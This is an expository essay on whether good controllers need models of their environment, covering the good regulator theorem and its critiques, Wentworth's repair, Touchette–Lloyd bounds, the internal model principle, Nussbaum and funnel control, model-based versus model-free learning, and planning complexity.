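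The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he had got stuck on the paper because it doesn't clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion, so he worked out his own version of what it must mean. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, called its title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematical paper. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit both with the objection that the theorem covers only some good regulators. For example, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two identical heaters is as good as any other, but the theorem doesn't show that it is a model. It isn't obvious that engineers should avoid such regulators, since a regulator without noise may be harder to build than one with some, as Thobani points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*.

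A second objection is that a constant response counts as a model. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. Its constant response is technically a function of the hole's position, but nobody could learn anything about the hole from it.

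Wentworth also objected that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state. In practice a regulator has raw data, such as a sensor reading, and must use it to choose the right response. The proof extends to this case as long as the data determine the state. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had worked out the state and ignored everything else in the data. But many kinds of machinery could behave this way, including a long list that pairs each possible reading with a response.

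The theorem scores regulators by entropy, so one that held the room at a constant 40°F would score as well as one that held it at 70°F. This is odd for a theorem about *good* regulators, but it causes less trouble than it might seem to. Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought confining the outcome was the hard part, and that where to confine it was a matter of choice. Wentworth showed that a version of the argument works if the regulator maximises expected utility instead.

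The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) compares the theorem's "model" with what AI systems learn. A system could learn a simplified version of its environment that records only which action is best in each state. This would be essentially a model in the theorem's sense, but it is also much the same as what model-free learning produces, a policy learned from rewards by trial without an explicit model of the environment. If that comparison is right, the theorem doesn't settle whether capable systems need models or only good policies.

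### Information kept for an unknown task

In 2021 Wentworth proposed a repair that changes the regulator's problem so that a list of responses to current data is no longer enough. The regulator first receives data $X$ about the system's state $S$ and stores something in a memory $M$. After losing access to $X$, it receives $Y$, which determines its task, and it must choose its response using only $M$ and $Y$.

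For example, suppose a controller reads a weather report in the afternoon and learns the price of fuel in the evening. If there is a frost and the heating is off, burst pipes will cost the owner \$1,000. The report implies either a 30% chance of frost, for an expected loss of \$300 without heating, or a 60% chance, for an expected loss of \$600. If heating the house for a night always costs \$100, the controller should heat it after either report and need not remember which one it read. But if heating might cost \$450, the controller has to remember, because at that price it should heat the house only if the chance of frost is 60%.

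Now suppose the cost might be anything between nothing and \$1,000. If two reports imply different chances of frost, some cost lies between the two expected losses, and at that cost the best responses differ, so the memory must distinguish the reports. Reports that imply the same chance of frost never require different responses, so a memory that stores no more than it needs stores them in the same way. Such a memory holds only the probability of frost, in some code.

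Wentworth's general result is that $M$ must be equivalent to $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities of the system's states given the data. It assumes that the regulator maximises expected utility perfectly and that its memory holds no more information than this requires. It also assumes that the task is independent of the earlier data, and that the possible tasks are varied enough that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities, the best response differs for at least one task. Wentworth also assumes that there is only one best policy, to keep the proof short.

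Perfect optimality is the assumption that real systems are least likely to meet. The assumption that the regulator stores no more than necessary matters less. Without it, the memory may also contain irrelevant details, but an optimal regulator still needs the probabilities.

This supports the information reading in a way the original theorem doesn't, because it ties how much information a regulator must hold to the range of tasks it might face. A controller whose fuel always costs \$100 could ignore both reports in the example. But the memory holds only a belief about the weather, not the fact that heating prevents burst pipes. That knowledge is in the rule that combines $M$ with $Y$, and the rule could still be a table of stored responses. A 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, about agents that can pursue many goals, does concern the effects of actions.

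### One bit from a sensor

In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd asked how far a controller can reduce uncertainty about a system, given how much it knows about the system's state. Let $S$ be the state before the controller acts, $S'$ the state afterwards, and $C$ the controller's choice of action. Their bound is

$$H(S) - H(S') \le \Delta_{\text{open}} + I(S;C).$$

The left side is the reduction in uncertainty. $\Delta_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction that any one fixed action, taken without information about the state, can achieve from any starting probabilities. $I(S;C)$ is the mutual information between the state and the controller's choice, or the number of bits by which learning the choice reduces uncertainty about the state.

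A switch is on or off with equal probability, so its entropy is one bit. A controller is meant to turn it off, and can either flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the switch remains equally likely to be on or off, whichever action the controller takes. With a perfect sensor, the controller can flip the switch only when it is on, which reduces the entropy from one bit to zero. If the sensor is right only 90% of the time, flipping the switch whenever the sensor reads "on" leaves it off 90% of the time. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, equal to the information the sensor supplied.

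The proof of the bound starts with the occasions on which the controller chose a particular action. On those occasions it might as well have been acting blindly, so uncertainty fell by at most $\Delta_{\text{open}}$. Averaging over all its actions gives $H(S \mid C) - H(S' \mid C) \le \Delta_{\text{open}}$. By definition $H(S)$ exceeds $H(S \mid C)$ by $I(S;C)$, and $H(S')$ is at least as large as $H(S' \mid C)$, so $H(S) - H(S') \le \Delta_{\text{open}} + I(S;C)$.

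Control therefore needs information unless a fixed action always works, such as pressing a button that turns the switch off whatever its position. The information can come from a prediction or a sensor. Suppose someone alternates the switch between on and off each day. A controller programmed with this pattern and started on the right day can predict the switch's position, while one without the pattern can use a sensor. Each has one bit of information about the switch and can remove one bit of uncertainty.

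This counts against the look-ahead reading, since a controller can achieve the maximum reduction without comparing predicted results. It supports the information reading only if "information" includes information about the present. A thermostat that detects each minute whether the room is too cold receives at most one bit a minute, or up to 600 bits in a ten-hour night. None of those bits is about how quickly the room would warm up. The switch's controller does rely on one fact about consequences, that flipping the switch changes its position. That fact is built into its rule, much as the sign of $k$ was in the rubber-band demonstration, and the bound does not explain how it got there.

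### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Another way to defend the claim that every good regulator has a model is to redefine "having a model". Virgo and colleagues do this in response to research on artificial life, which has produced many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem applies to all such agents and shows that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new sensor readings arrive.

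Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat has two internal states, heating and idle. It becomes idle when its reading rises to 71°F and starts heating when the reading falls to 69°F. Once it has settled into this cycle, it is heating only at 69°F or 70°F and idle only at 70°F or 71°F.

An observer can use these facts to assign beliefs to the thermostat. When it is heating, it "believes" that the room is at 69°F or 70°F, and when it is idle, it "believes" that the room is at 70°F or 71°F. If it is heating and the next reading is 71°F, it becomes idle, and its new belief includes 71°F, as it should. If the next reading is instead 70°F, it keeps heating and its belief stays "69°F or 70°F". A careful reasoner would now be certain of 70°F, but Virgo and colleagues let agents forget information as long as they never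 rule out the truth.

The general construction works in the same way. Let $x$ be the agent's internal state and $y$ the state of its environment. The observer chooses a set of good pairs $(x,y)$, such as all those in which the room is between 69°F and 71°F. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $F$ of good pairs that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The beliefs are then

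$$B(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in F\,\}.$$

Because a pair in $F$ always leads to another pair in $F$, the environment's next state is always among those that the agent's next belief allows. Because every pair in $F$ is good, the agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. The converse also holds, so good regulation is equivalent to having consistent beliefs of this kind. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and it guarantees success only if the agent and environment start inside $F$.

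The definition is so broad that even a doorstop counts as having a model. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated its surroundings are. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and don't think anyone has to take it seriously. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects would change with the evidence and reflect what the detective really knows. Virgo and colleagues expect many systems of interest to lie between the two. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that designers should always start by building a model.

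The observer also has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which set $F$ to use, and must know how the environment works before attributing a model of it to the agent. A thermostat that works equally well in a draughty attic and a well-insulated cellar can be interpreted as having a model of either one, even though it follows the same rule in both.

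Although the theorem applies to every good regulator, it gives the information reading little support, because that reading requires predictions that an observer can recover from the system, and here the observer supplies most of them. Thobani suggests a stricter standard, on which a genuine model makes predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour, as a detective's theory of a case does and a doorstop's "belief" does not.

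### Shared information between regulator and world

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, avoids the observer's choice of beliefs by defining a model in terms of program length. The algorithmic complexity $K(x)$ of a record $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An hour of steady temperature has low complexity, because a short program can print the same number over and over. An hour of irregular temperatures has high complexity. The information that a world $W$ shares with a regulator $R$ is

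$$M(W{:}R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R),$$

which is the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately. If this is more than zero, apart from small technical corrections, Ruffini counts the regulator as containing a model of the world.

Success is measured in the same units. Let $\Delta$ be the complexity of the world's output with the regulator switched off minus its complexity with the regulator switched on. Ruffini treats the world and regulator as programs, gives shorter programs higher prior probability, and proves that

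$$P(W,R \mid x) \le C \cdot 2^{M(W:R)} \cdot 2^{-\Delta},$$

where $x$ is the output with the regulator on and $C$ is a constant. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of $\Delta$ halves the bound. Ruffini concludes that strong regulation makes low shared information exponentially unlikely. If the regulator removes 1,000 bits of complexity, for example, the probability that it shares fewer than 980 bits with the world would be about one in a million, up to a constant factor.

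This would strongly support the information reading, but it seems to face a simple counterexample. Suppose a radio plays the news unless something holds down its mute button, and the regulator is a brick resting on the button. The brick replaces highly complex sound with silence, so $\Delta$ is enormous and the brick is an excellent regulator. Yet it shares almost no information with the broadcast, because a regulator can't share more information with the world than it contains, and a program for "always press the button" is very short.

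This example doesn't contradict the inequality because, as Ruffini notes, its probability depends only on the output with the regulator on. Someone who hears only silence should think it more likely that the radio has nothing to play than that a brick is muting the news. Once they lift the brick and hear the news, they can rule out the simpler explanation and no longer have any reason to think that low shared information is unlikely. The inequality is useful for guessing what produced a simple record, but it doesn't show that a strong regulator must contain much information about the world. A more demanding task might require it to, as in Wentworth's repair. For example, a device that muted only the advertisements would have to share some information with the broadcast, if only about what distinguishes advertisements from news.

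Ruffini also argues that a regulator acts as if it had an objective and a planner, but adds that this represents its behaviour and makes no claim about its mechanism. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a regulator must look ahead. Even an on/off thermostat counts as having a model by this definition, because its rule reflects the fact that heating warms the room. Ruffini contrasts this with the internal model principle, a result from control engineering that defines a model much more strictly. By that standard, the thermostat lacks the internal model it would need to hold the room at exactly the chosen temperature, and the room keeps drifting slightly above and below it.

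## Control engineering: when a controller needs a model and when it does not

In 1976, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, which specifies what a controller must contain to remove an error completely and keep doing so when the details of the system vary. In Wonham's later wording, which Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023) quote in *Funnel control*, the controller must use feedback and include "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". Exogenous signals, such as disturbances, come from outside the system.

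The heated room shows what this means. Let $x$ be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm, $u$ the change the controller makes to the usual heating, and $d$ the heat from other sources. Suppose that, with time in hours,

$$x' = -x + u + d.$$

The term $-x$ represents heat leaking away. Someone lights the oven, so $d = 1$. If the controller does nothing, the room ends up 1 degree too warm.

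A proportional controller adjusts the heating in proportion to the error. With the law $u = -9x$, the equation becomes $x' = -10x + 1$, and the room settles at $x = 0.1$. A stronger response reduces the error but never removes it, and even $u = -99x$ leaves an error of 0.01. The controller turns the heating down only while there is an error, so if the error disappeared, the heating would return to normal and the oven would warm the room again.

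An integral term removes the error by adding it up over time. Let $w$ be the running total, with

$$w' = 16x, \qquad u = -9x - w.$$

The total changes whenever there is an error, so the system can settle only at $x = 0$. The heating must then cancel the oven, so $w = d = 1$. If the integral term starts when the error is 0.1, the error is 0.018 after an hour and 0.002 after two, while $w$ rises to 0.86 and then 0.98.

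The integrator is a copy of the disturbance only in the sense that a constant disturbance obeys $d' = 0$ and the integrator obeys $w' = 0$ once the error is zero. If the disturbance has a different form, the copy is wrong and an error remains. When $d$ grows by 1 every hour, the same controller leaves the room 0.06 degrees too warm. When $d$ varies as $\sin t$, the room's temperature swings by about 0.055 degrees either way. To remove that error, the controller needs a part that can oscillate by itself at the same frequency.

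But the controller doesn't need a copy of the room. Suppose the room leaks heat three times as fast and has a heater twice as strong, so that $x' = -3x + 2u + d$. The same controller removes the error, and $w$ settles at 0.5. Someone who sees only that $w = 0.5$ can't tell whether the room is the original one with a weaker oven or the new one.

The principle depends on the requirement that control be robust. The fixed correction $u = -9x - 1$ also brings the original room to exactly the right temperature when $d = 1$, without an integrator. But it leaves an error of 0.02 if $d$ is 1.2, and it makes the new room slightly too cold. The integrator handles both changes because it sets the size of the correction from the error. It doesn't forecast when anyone will light the oven, or compare what would happen under different heater settings.

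### What the principle assumes

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, state the assumptions behind an abstract version of the principle. They divide the world into a controller, a plant (the thing controlled, here the room) and an environment that produces the disturbances. Neither the plant nor the controller can affect the environment. From any starting point, the whole system must eventually reach its target states and stay there. After that, the controller's internal changes must no longer depend on the plant.

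From these assumptions they prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself. To reach the usual conclusion, that it models the environment, they must also assume that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. They call this assumption strong and hard to motivate.

"Models" has a precise meaning here. If $F$ takes the larger system from one state to the next and $G$ does the same for the controller, there must be a map $\mu$ from the system's states onto the controller's such that

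$$\mu(F(s)) = G(\mu(s)).$$

This has the same form as Heylighen and Joslyn's condition for a good model, except that it does not include an action. The internal model describes how the disturbance changes but not what would happen if the heater did something else, so it is not a predictive model as defined at the start.

The integral controller meets the assumption of independence from the plant, because $w$ stays constant when the error is zero. An ordinary thermostat doesn't, since it must keep responding to its thermometer even while the room stays within the permitted range. Baltieri and colleagues give the similar exception of a controller that must keep reacting to noise to hold a system within a margin. So the proof doesn't cover many controllers that are good enough for their purpose.

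For the controllers it does cover, Baltieri and colleagues show that an observer can interpret the internal model as a set of beliefs. The controller's belief is the set of environment states that $\mu$ maps to its present state, and it changes consistently with Bayesian updating. Their version only sorts states into possible and impossible, without probabilities. When $w = 1$, for example, the integrator is interpreted as believing that $d = 1$. But observations do not inform these beliefs. The interpretation applies only after the controller has succeeded, and the integrator got its information before then, as the error pushed $w$ from 0 to 1.

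The internal model principle supports a small part of the information reading. A controller that removes a class of disturbances exactly and robustly must carry information about the form they take. Biologists have applied this idea to organisms as simple as bacteria. But somebody or something must still determine which class of disturbances the controller can handle. Wonham called the environment in his theory a "convenient fiction" for specifying that class.

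### Control without knowing which way actions push

The integral controller works only because its designer knew that more heating warms the room. Kennaway conceded that a thermostat's designer has this knowledge. In the 1980s, control theorists asked whether a controller could work without it.

Suppose $x' = ax + bu$, where $a$ and $b$ are unknown constants and $b$ is not zero. If $a$ is positive, $x$ grows unless the controller does something about it. A designer who knows only that $b$ is positive can use $u = -kx$ with $k$ larger than $a/b$, but can't calculate how large that is. The solution is to let $k$ increase for as long as there is an error, by setting $k' = x^2$. Then

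$$(x^2)' = 2(a - bk)x^2 = 2(a - bk)k',$$

and integrating gives

$$x^2 = x_0^2 + 2a(k - k_0) - b(k^2 - k_0^2),$$

where $x_0$ and $k_0$ are the starting values. If $a = b = 1$, $x_0 = 1$ and $k_0 = 0$, this is $x^2 = 1 + 2k - k^2$. Since $x^2$ can't be negative, $k$ can't exceed $1 + \sqrt 2$, or about 2.41. The error rises to 1.41, then falls towards zero as $k$ approaches that value.

Without the sign of $b$, the designer doesn't know whether to use $-k$ or $+k$. In 1983 the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth controller could stabilise every system of this kind. Roger Nussbaum, a mathematician, proved him wrong the same year. One version of Nussbaum's controller is

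$$u = N(k)\,x, \qquad k' = x^2, \qquad N(k) = k^2\cos k.$$

As $k$ increases, $N(k)$ swings between positive and negative values, and each swing is larger than the last. If the controller pushes the wrong way, the error grows, which increases $k$ until the push reverses. The same integration as before gives

$$x^2 = x_0^2 + 2a(k - k_0) + 2b\int_{k_0}^{k} N(\kappa)\,d\kappa.$$

If $k$ grew without limit, the average of $N$ would swing arbitrarily far above and below zero. Whatever the sign of $b$, the right side would then become negative at some point, which is impossible. So $k$ must stop growing, and $x$ goes to zero.

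With $a = 1$, $x_0 = 1$ and $k_0 = 0$ again, if $b = 1$, the error peaks at about 2.3 and $k$ stops near 2.80, where $N(k)$ is about $-7.4$. If $b = -1$, the error peaks at about 7.1 and $k$ stops near 6.13, where $N(k)$ is about $+37$. The same law ends up pushing in the correct direction in both systems, even though those directions are opposite.

Nussbaum's controller starts without information about which way its actions push and gets it by trial. Once $k$ has settled, an observer can read the sign of $b$ from the sign of $N(k)$. This fits the information reading, but success doesn't always reveal the direction. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, constructed a system in which an input $u$ has an effect proportional to $u\sin(\ln(1+|u|))$. The effect keeps changing direction as the input gets larger, so a strong enough push either way can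 have the right effect. They proved that the same feedback law works on this system with either sign. They admit that the example may look artificial, but one counterexample is enough to show that success can leave the direction undetermined.

Nussbaum's designer still has to know that the plant is linear and has one changing quantity, which the controller can measure. Measurement errors also cause serious trouble. Because $k$ grows with the square of the *measured* error, persistent noise can keep it growing after the real error has gone, which moves $N(k)$ past good values and back to bad ones. Fu and Barmish (1986) showed how this can happen in a simulation in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, and warned that even an arbitrarily small disturbance of this kind may make the system unstable.

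Constant disturbances cause a related problem even when the designer knows the sign. The survey by Berger and colleagues gives an example with $x' = u + d$, where $d$ approaches 3 and the controller is the simpler one, $u = -kx$ with $k' = x^2$. The error shrinks as $(1+t)^{-1/3}$, but $k$ grows without limit. When the error reaches 0.1, $k$ is 27, and at 0.01 it is 297. The controller has to keep supplying a correction of about $-3$ forever. An integrator would store that value, but this controller can only produce it by multiplying a shrinking error by a growing $k$.

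### Searching through every setting

Nussbaum's controller adjusts only one number. In 1985 Bengt Mårtensson, at the Lund Institute of Technology, extended the idea to linear systems with any number of inputs, outputs and internal variables. His controller searches through all possible settings until it finds one that works (Mårtensson 1985, *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems*).

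A linear controller's settings are a list of numbers, so each combination of settings is a point in a space with many dimensions. If one combination stabilises the plant, so do all combinations close enough to it. The combinations that work therefore fill a region with some width, and a path that comes arbitrarily close to every point in the space must eventually enter it. Such a path is easy to construct. For example, a line that winds around a doughnut at an irrational slope never closes up, and it eventually passes arbitrarily close to every point on the surface.

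The controller moves along its path of settings at a speed that depends on the size of its measurements and actions. These stay large or grow under a bad setting, which keeps the controller moving, but die away under a good one, so it slows down. It might still leave a region of good settings before stopping, but the path enters such regions infinitely often. Its position depends on a very slowly increasing function of the accumulated signals, so on later visits it covers less distance each time before the signals die away. Mårtensson proved that it eventually stops inside a good region and that the plant's state goes to zero.

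The designer must supply one number, the amount of internal memory that some fixed controller would need to stabilise the plant. Mårtensson then showed how to search over this number as well, leaving only the assumptions that the plant is linear and doesn't change, and that some linear controller would stabilise it. That so little knowledge is enough is a strong argument against the idea that a designer must be able to predict what the controller's actions will do.

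Mårtensson's controller is weak evidence about engineering practice. He himself called it "absolutely useless for every practical purpose" except as a proof that such control is possible. Fu and Barmish simulated a controller of this type on the one-variable plant with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$. The error started at 1 and reached 300,000 before the controller brought it down. A real plant would have failed long before then. Like Dennett's Skinnerian animal at the cliff edge, the controller has to try an action to find out that it is harmful, and the trial itself can be fatal.

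Fu and Barmish avoided such excursions by making stronger assumptions. The designer must know an upper limit on the number of the plant's internal variables and a bounded set that contains every plant the controller might have to control. There is then a finite list of settings that includes at least one that works for each possible plant. The controller tries the first setting and checks whether the output shrinks as fast as it should. If not, it moves to the next, and it never has to go through the list more than once. They proved that the error stays below a fixed multiple of its starting size and shrinks exponentially.

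The designer calculates what each setting would do to the plants it suits, then uses the result to decide how fast the output should shrink. Fu and Barmish therefore put prediction back into the design, although the finished controller only measures the output and switches settings. The comparison with Mårtensson suggests that prior knowledge of a plant may matter less for whether control is possible than for how much damage the controller does before it brings the plant under control.

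### Keeping the error within bounds

Funnel control, which Achim Ilchmann, Eugene Ryan and Chris Sangwin introduced in 2002, takes a different route. The designer chooses limits for the error that can narrow over time, like a funnel, and the controller keeps the error between them. If the limits at time $t$ are $\pm 1/\varphi(t)$ and $e$ is the error, the law is

$$u = -k\,e, \qquad k = \frac{\varphi}{1 - (\varphi e)^2}.$$

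In the middle of the funnel, $k$ equals $\varphi$, and it grows towards infinity as the error approaches either limit. It falls again when the error shrinks, whereas $k$ never decreases in Nussbaum's law.

Suppose the room has to stay within 0.1 degrees of the target, so that $\varphi = 10$. With $d = 1$, the room settles about 0.06 degrees too warm. If five ovens make $d = 5$, the error rises only to about 0.09 degrees, because the controller's response gets much stronger near the limit. The proportional law $u = -9x$ would leave an error of 0.5 degrees with the same five ovens.

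This controller has no integrator or other copy of the disturbance. The internal model principle doesn't apply because the error never has to reach zero. Similarly, a controller needs a component that can reproduce a moving target's motion to follow it exactly, but a funnel controller can follow any bounded target within a set tolerance if the target's rate of change is also bounded. Whether a controller needs a model can therefore depend on whether it must keep a room at exactly 70°F or within a tenth of a degree of 70°F, a difference that may not matter to the people in the room.

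In theory, letting the funnel narrow to nothing eliminates the remaining error. But Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2020) point out in *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* that the controller must then multiply a very large number by a very small one, which computers do inaccurately.

For a linear plant, the designer doesn't have to know the equations' coefficients or even how many internal variables there are. But several general facts about the plant have to hold:

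- The designer must know how directly the input affects the output. A heater affects the rate at which the temperature changes, while a motor affects the rate at which a cart's *speed* changes, which calls for a more complicated controller.
- Any part of the plant that the output doesn't reveal must settle down by itself. It is no use holding a tank's temperature steady if the water level, which nobody measures, keeps rising until the tank overflows.
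- The input must be strong enough. With five ovens on, the controller has to reduce the heating by 4.9 units. If it can only reduce it by 3, the room ends up 2 degrees too warm, well outside the funnel.

Engineers can often check these conditions. The 2020 paper lists applications including wind turbines, industrial motors, cruise control and artificial ventilation of patients. As evidence that useful control can do without a detailed model, funnel control is therefore much better than Mårtensson's search.

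### What a model saves

If control is possible without a model, a model may still make it cheaper to learn. Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, measured the saving on a standard problem in control theory. The state $x_t$ is a list of $n$ numbers, the action $u_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t.$$

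The matrix $A$ describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, $B$ describes how the actions affect the state, and $w_t$ is random noise. The controller has to keep the total penalty low. The penalty grows with the square of the state and of the actions, so an error of 2 adds four times as much as an error of 1.

A designer who knows $A$ and $B$ can work out the best law backwards from the last step, as Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) explain in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*. At each step, the law multiplies the current state by a matrix calculated in advance. In a one-variable example with no penalty on actions and $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.5u_t + w_t$, the best law is $u_t = -1.8x_t$, because it cancels the old error and leaves only the new noise.

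Tu and Recht compared two ways to find the law when $A$ and $B$ are unknown. Both learn from $N$ practice rounds of $T$ steps each. The model-based method takes random actions, estimates $A$ and $B$ from what happens, and calculates the law as if the estimates were correct. In the one-variable example, estimating the 0.9 as 0.85 would give $u_t = -1.7x_t$, which leaves a twentieth of each error uncancelled. The model-free method, policy gradient, starts with some law and adds small random changes to its actions. It then adjusts the law towards the changes that led to lower costs, without estimating $A$ or $B$.

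Costs vary for many reasons unrelated to a particular action, so policy gradient usually subtracts a "baseline", an estimate of the cost to expect whatever the action. Tu and Recht tried a simple baseline and two better ones, the value and advantage baselines. The table shows how each method's excess cost (the amount above the lowest possible cost) scales, and gives the value of the scaling expression for $n = 10$, $d = 5$ and $T = 20$.

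| Method | Excess cost grows as | In this case | Rounds needed, relative to the model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | $nd/N$ | $50/N$ | 1 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | $T^2dn^3/N$ | $2{,}000{,}000/N$ | 40,000 |
| Policy gradient, value baseline | $Tdn^2/N$ | $10{,}000/N$ | 200 |
| Policy gradient, advantage baseline | $d^2n/N$ | $250/N$ | 5 |

If the model-based method needed 100 rounds, policy gradient would need about 4 million with the simple baseline and 500 with the best one. These figures show only the scaling, since the formulas leave out constant factors and hold only for large $N$. The comparison still gives policy gradient an advantage, because its better baselines depend on $A$ and $B$, which describe the plant. Tu and Recht supplied the exact values, but in practice the method would have to estimate them.

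The result covers a family of systems in which actions carry no penalty and can completely cancel the predictable part of the next state. Tu and Recht chose this family partly because policy gradient is guaranteed to find the best law there. They also proved that, for this family, no method of learning from such rounds can improve on the model-based scaling. The model-based method also benefits from the plant being linear, which allows a linear model to become as accurate as one likes. In messier problems, a model of the wrong form can lead to a bad law however much data there is. Tu and Recht mention the common view among practitioners that model-free methods learn more slowly but often end up performing better because they avoid this problem.

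Both methods end with the same kind of controller, a fixed matrix that multiplies the current state. This controller doesn't look ahead, and an observer couldn't tell which method produced it, so the result doesn't support the look-ahead reading. It does show that prediction during learning can save a great many trials, which matters most when each trial is slow, expensive or dangerous.

### Tuning an industrial controller

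Most industrial control uses a simpler device, the PID controller. The letters stand for the three terms in its law, proportional, integral and derivative:

$$u = -\left(K_p\,x + K_i\int x\,dt + K_d\,x'\right).$$

The room's integral controller was a PID controller with $K_p = 9$, $K_i = 16$ and $K_d = 0$. The derivative term responds to how fast the error $x$ is changing and contains a rudimentary forecast. If $\tau = K_d/K_p$, the proportional and derivative terms together equal $K_p(x + \tau x')$, and $x + \tau x'$ is what the error will be after a time $\tau$ if it keeps changing at its present rate. For example, if a room is 1 degree too cold but is warming by 0.2 degrees a minute, a controller with $\tau = 3$ minutes responds as if the room were only 0.4 degrees too cold. But the forecast doesn't depend on what the controller does next, so the controller can't use it to compare actions.

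The three constants have to suit the plant. An engineer can calculate them from a model of the plant, or adjust them and watch the result. An automatic procedure, which Matni and colleagues describe as successful, can also set them. For a short time, a relay replaces the controller and switches the input back and forth, much as a thermostat does, which makes the output oscillate. The size and period of the oscillation show how strongly and how quickly the plant responds, and a formula converts these two numbers into the constants. The two numbers are a very crude model of the plant, and the controller does not use them after the constants are set.

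The tuning of a PID loop may rely on a model in the engineer's calculations or in the tuning formula, or on no model if the engineer found the constants by trial. In the first two cases the loop fits the strict form of the earlier-work reading, because somebody predicted how plants of that kind would respond. A loop tuned purely by trial fits only the loose form. In every case, the integral term adds its small copy of a constant disturbance, even if the engineer doesn't know the internal model principle.

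Model predictive control, which is common in oil refineries and chemical plants, uses an explicit model of the plant to look ahead. At each step, the controller computes the likely results of different sequences of actions, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. This is useful when a plant responds slowly, has many interacting parts, or must stay within strict limits. Often the predictive controller only sets targets, and lower-level PID loops reach them.

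The two kinds of controller differ most clearly when an action's effect changes, as in Kenton and colleagues' test. A predictive controller, like the chess program, needs only a corrected model to keep working. The room's integral controller can cope with a stronger heater, but like the thermostat, it fails if the heater starts to cool the room.

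## Planning theory: looking ahead against storing responses

Planning theory, a branch of artificial intelligence research, deals with tasks made of separate steps. A system can predict the results of its actions when it needs to act, or it can store a response to each situation beforehand. A combination lock with six dials of ten settings each illustrates what each option requires. Its handle opens the door only when every dial is set correctly.

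Someone who doesn't know the combination can try the $10^6$ possibilities one by one, pulling the handle after each, which takes about 500,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its right setting, she can solve the dials separately, trying an average of 5.5 settings per dial, or 33 altogether. Now suppose she has a drawing of the mechanism that shows, for each setting of each dial, whether the notch in that dial's disc lines up with the bolt. She can look up at most 60 entries, set the dials and open the door at the first attempt.

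### Searching with a model

In a classical planning problem, a state is a list of the facts that are currently true. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. For example, turning dial 1 from 4 to 7 requires the fact "dial 1 is at 4", deletes it and adds "dial 1 is at 7". Opening the door requires six facts, one for each dial, and adds "the door is open". If state $S$ meets the preconditions of action $a$, the next state is

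$$S' = (S \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a),$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ and $\text{add}(a)$ are the facts that the action deletes and adds. The action descriptions are therefore a predictive model.

A planner, a program that looks for such sequences, can search forwards or backwards. Searching forwards, it computes the result of each available action, then the results of the actions available after those, until it reaches the goal. For the lock, this could mean checking a million dial positions. Searching backwards, it takes the preconditions of opening the door as new goals, which gives it six separate goals, each achieved by one turn of one dial. This is the backward chaining that Döhl's chimpanzees needed for their boxes. The philosopher John Pollock holds in *Goal Regression* that human planning generally works this way, and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle.

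Having a model doesn't by itself make planning quick. With the same drawing of the lock, a search can involve a million imagined positions, or at most 60 lookups if it uses the fact that the dials work independently. A cruder model that showed only whether a complete combination would open the door would remove the need for physical attempts, but finding the combination would still take about 500,000 checks on average.

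### The cost of looking ahead

The lock is easy to plan for because setting one dial never disturbs another. But in many problems, an action that achieves one condition destroys another. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied problems of this general kind, written in STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s. He proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

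PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and every known method of solving one takes exponential time in the worst case.

A planning problem with a short description can require a very long plan. In one example, a row of $n$ switches starts with all of them off. A switch can be turned on only when every switch before it is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. The row works as a binary counter, so getting all the switches on together takes $2^n - 1$ actions, which is more than a billion for 30 switches.

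A program can establish that such a plan exists without writing it out. It looks for a halfway state that is reachable from the start in half the permitted steps, and from which the goal is reachable in the other half. It checks each half the same way. The program needs little memory because it stores only one halfway state for each level of halving. But it may have to try every possible state as the halfway point at every level, which can take an enormous amount of time.

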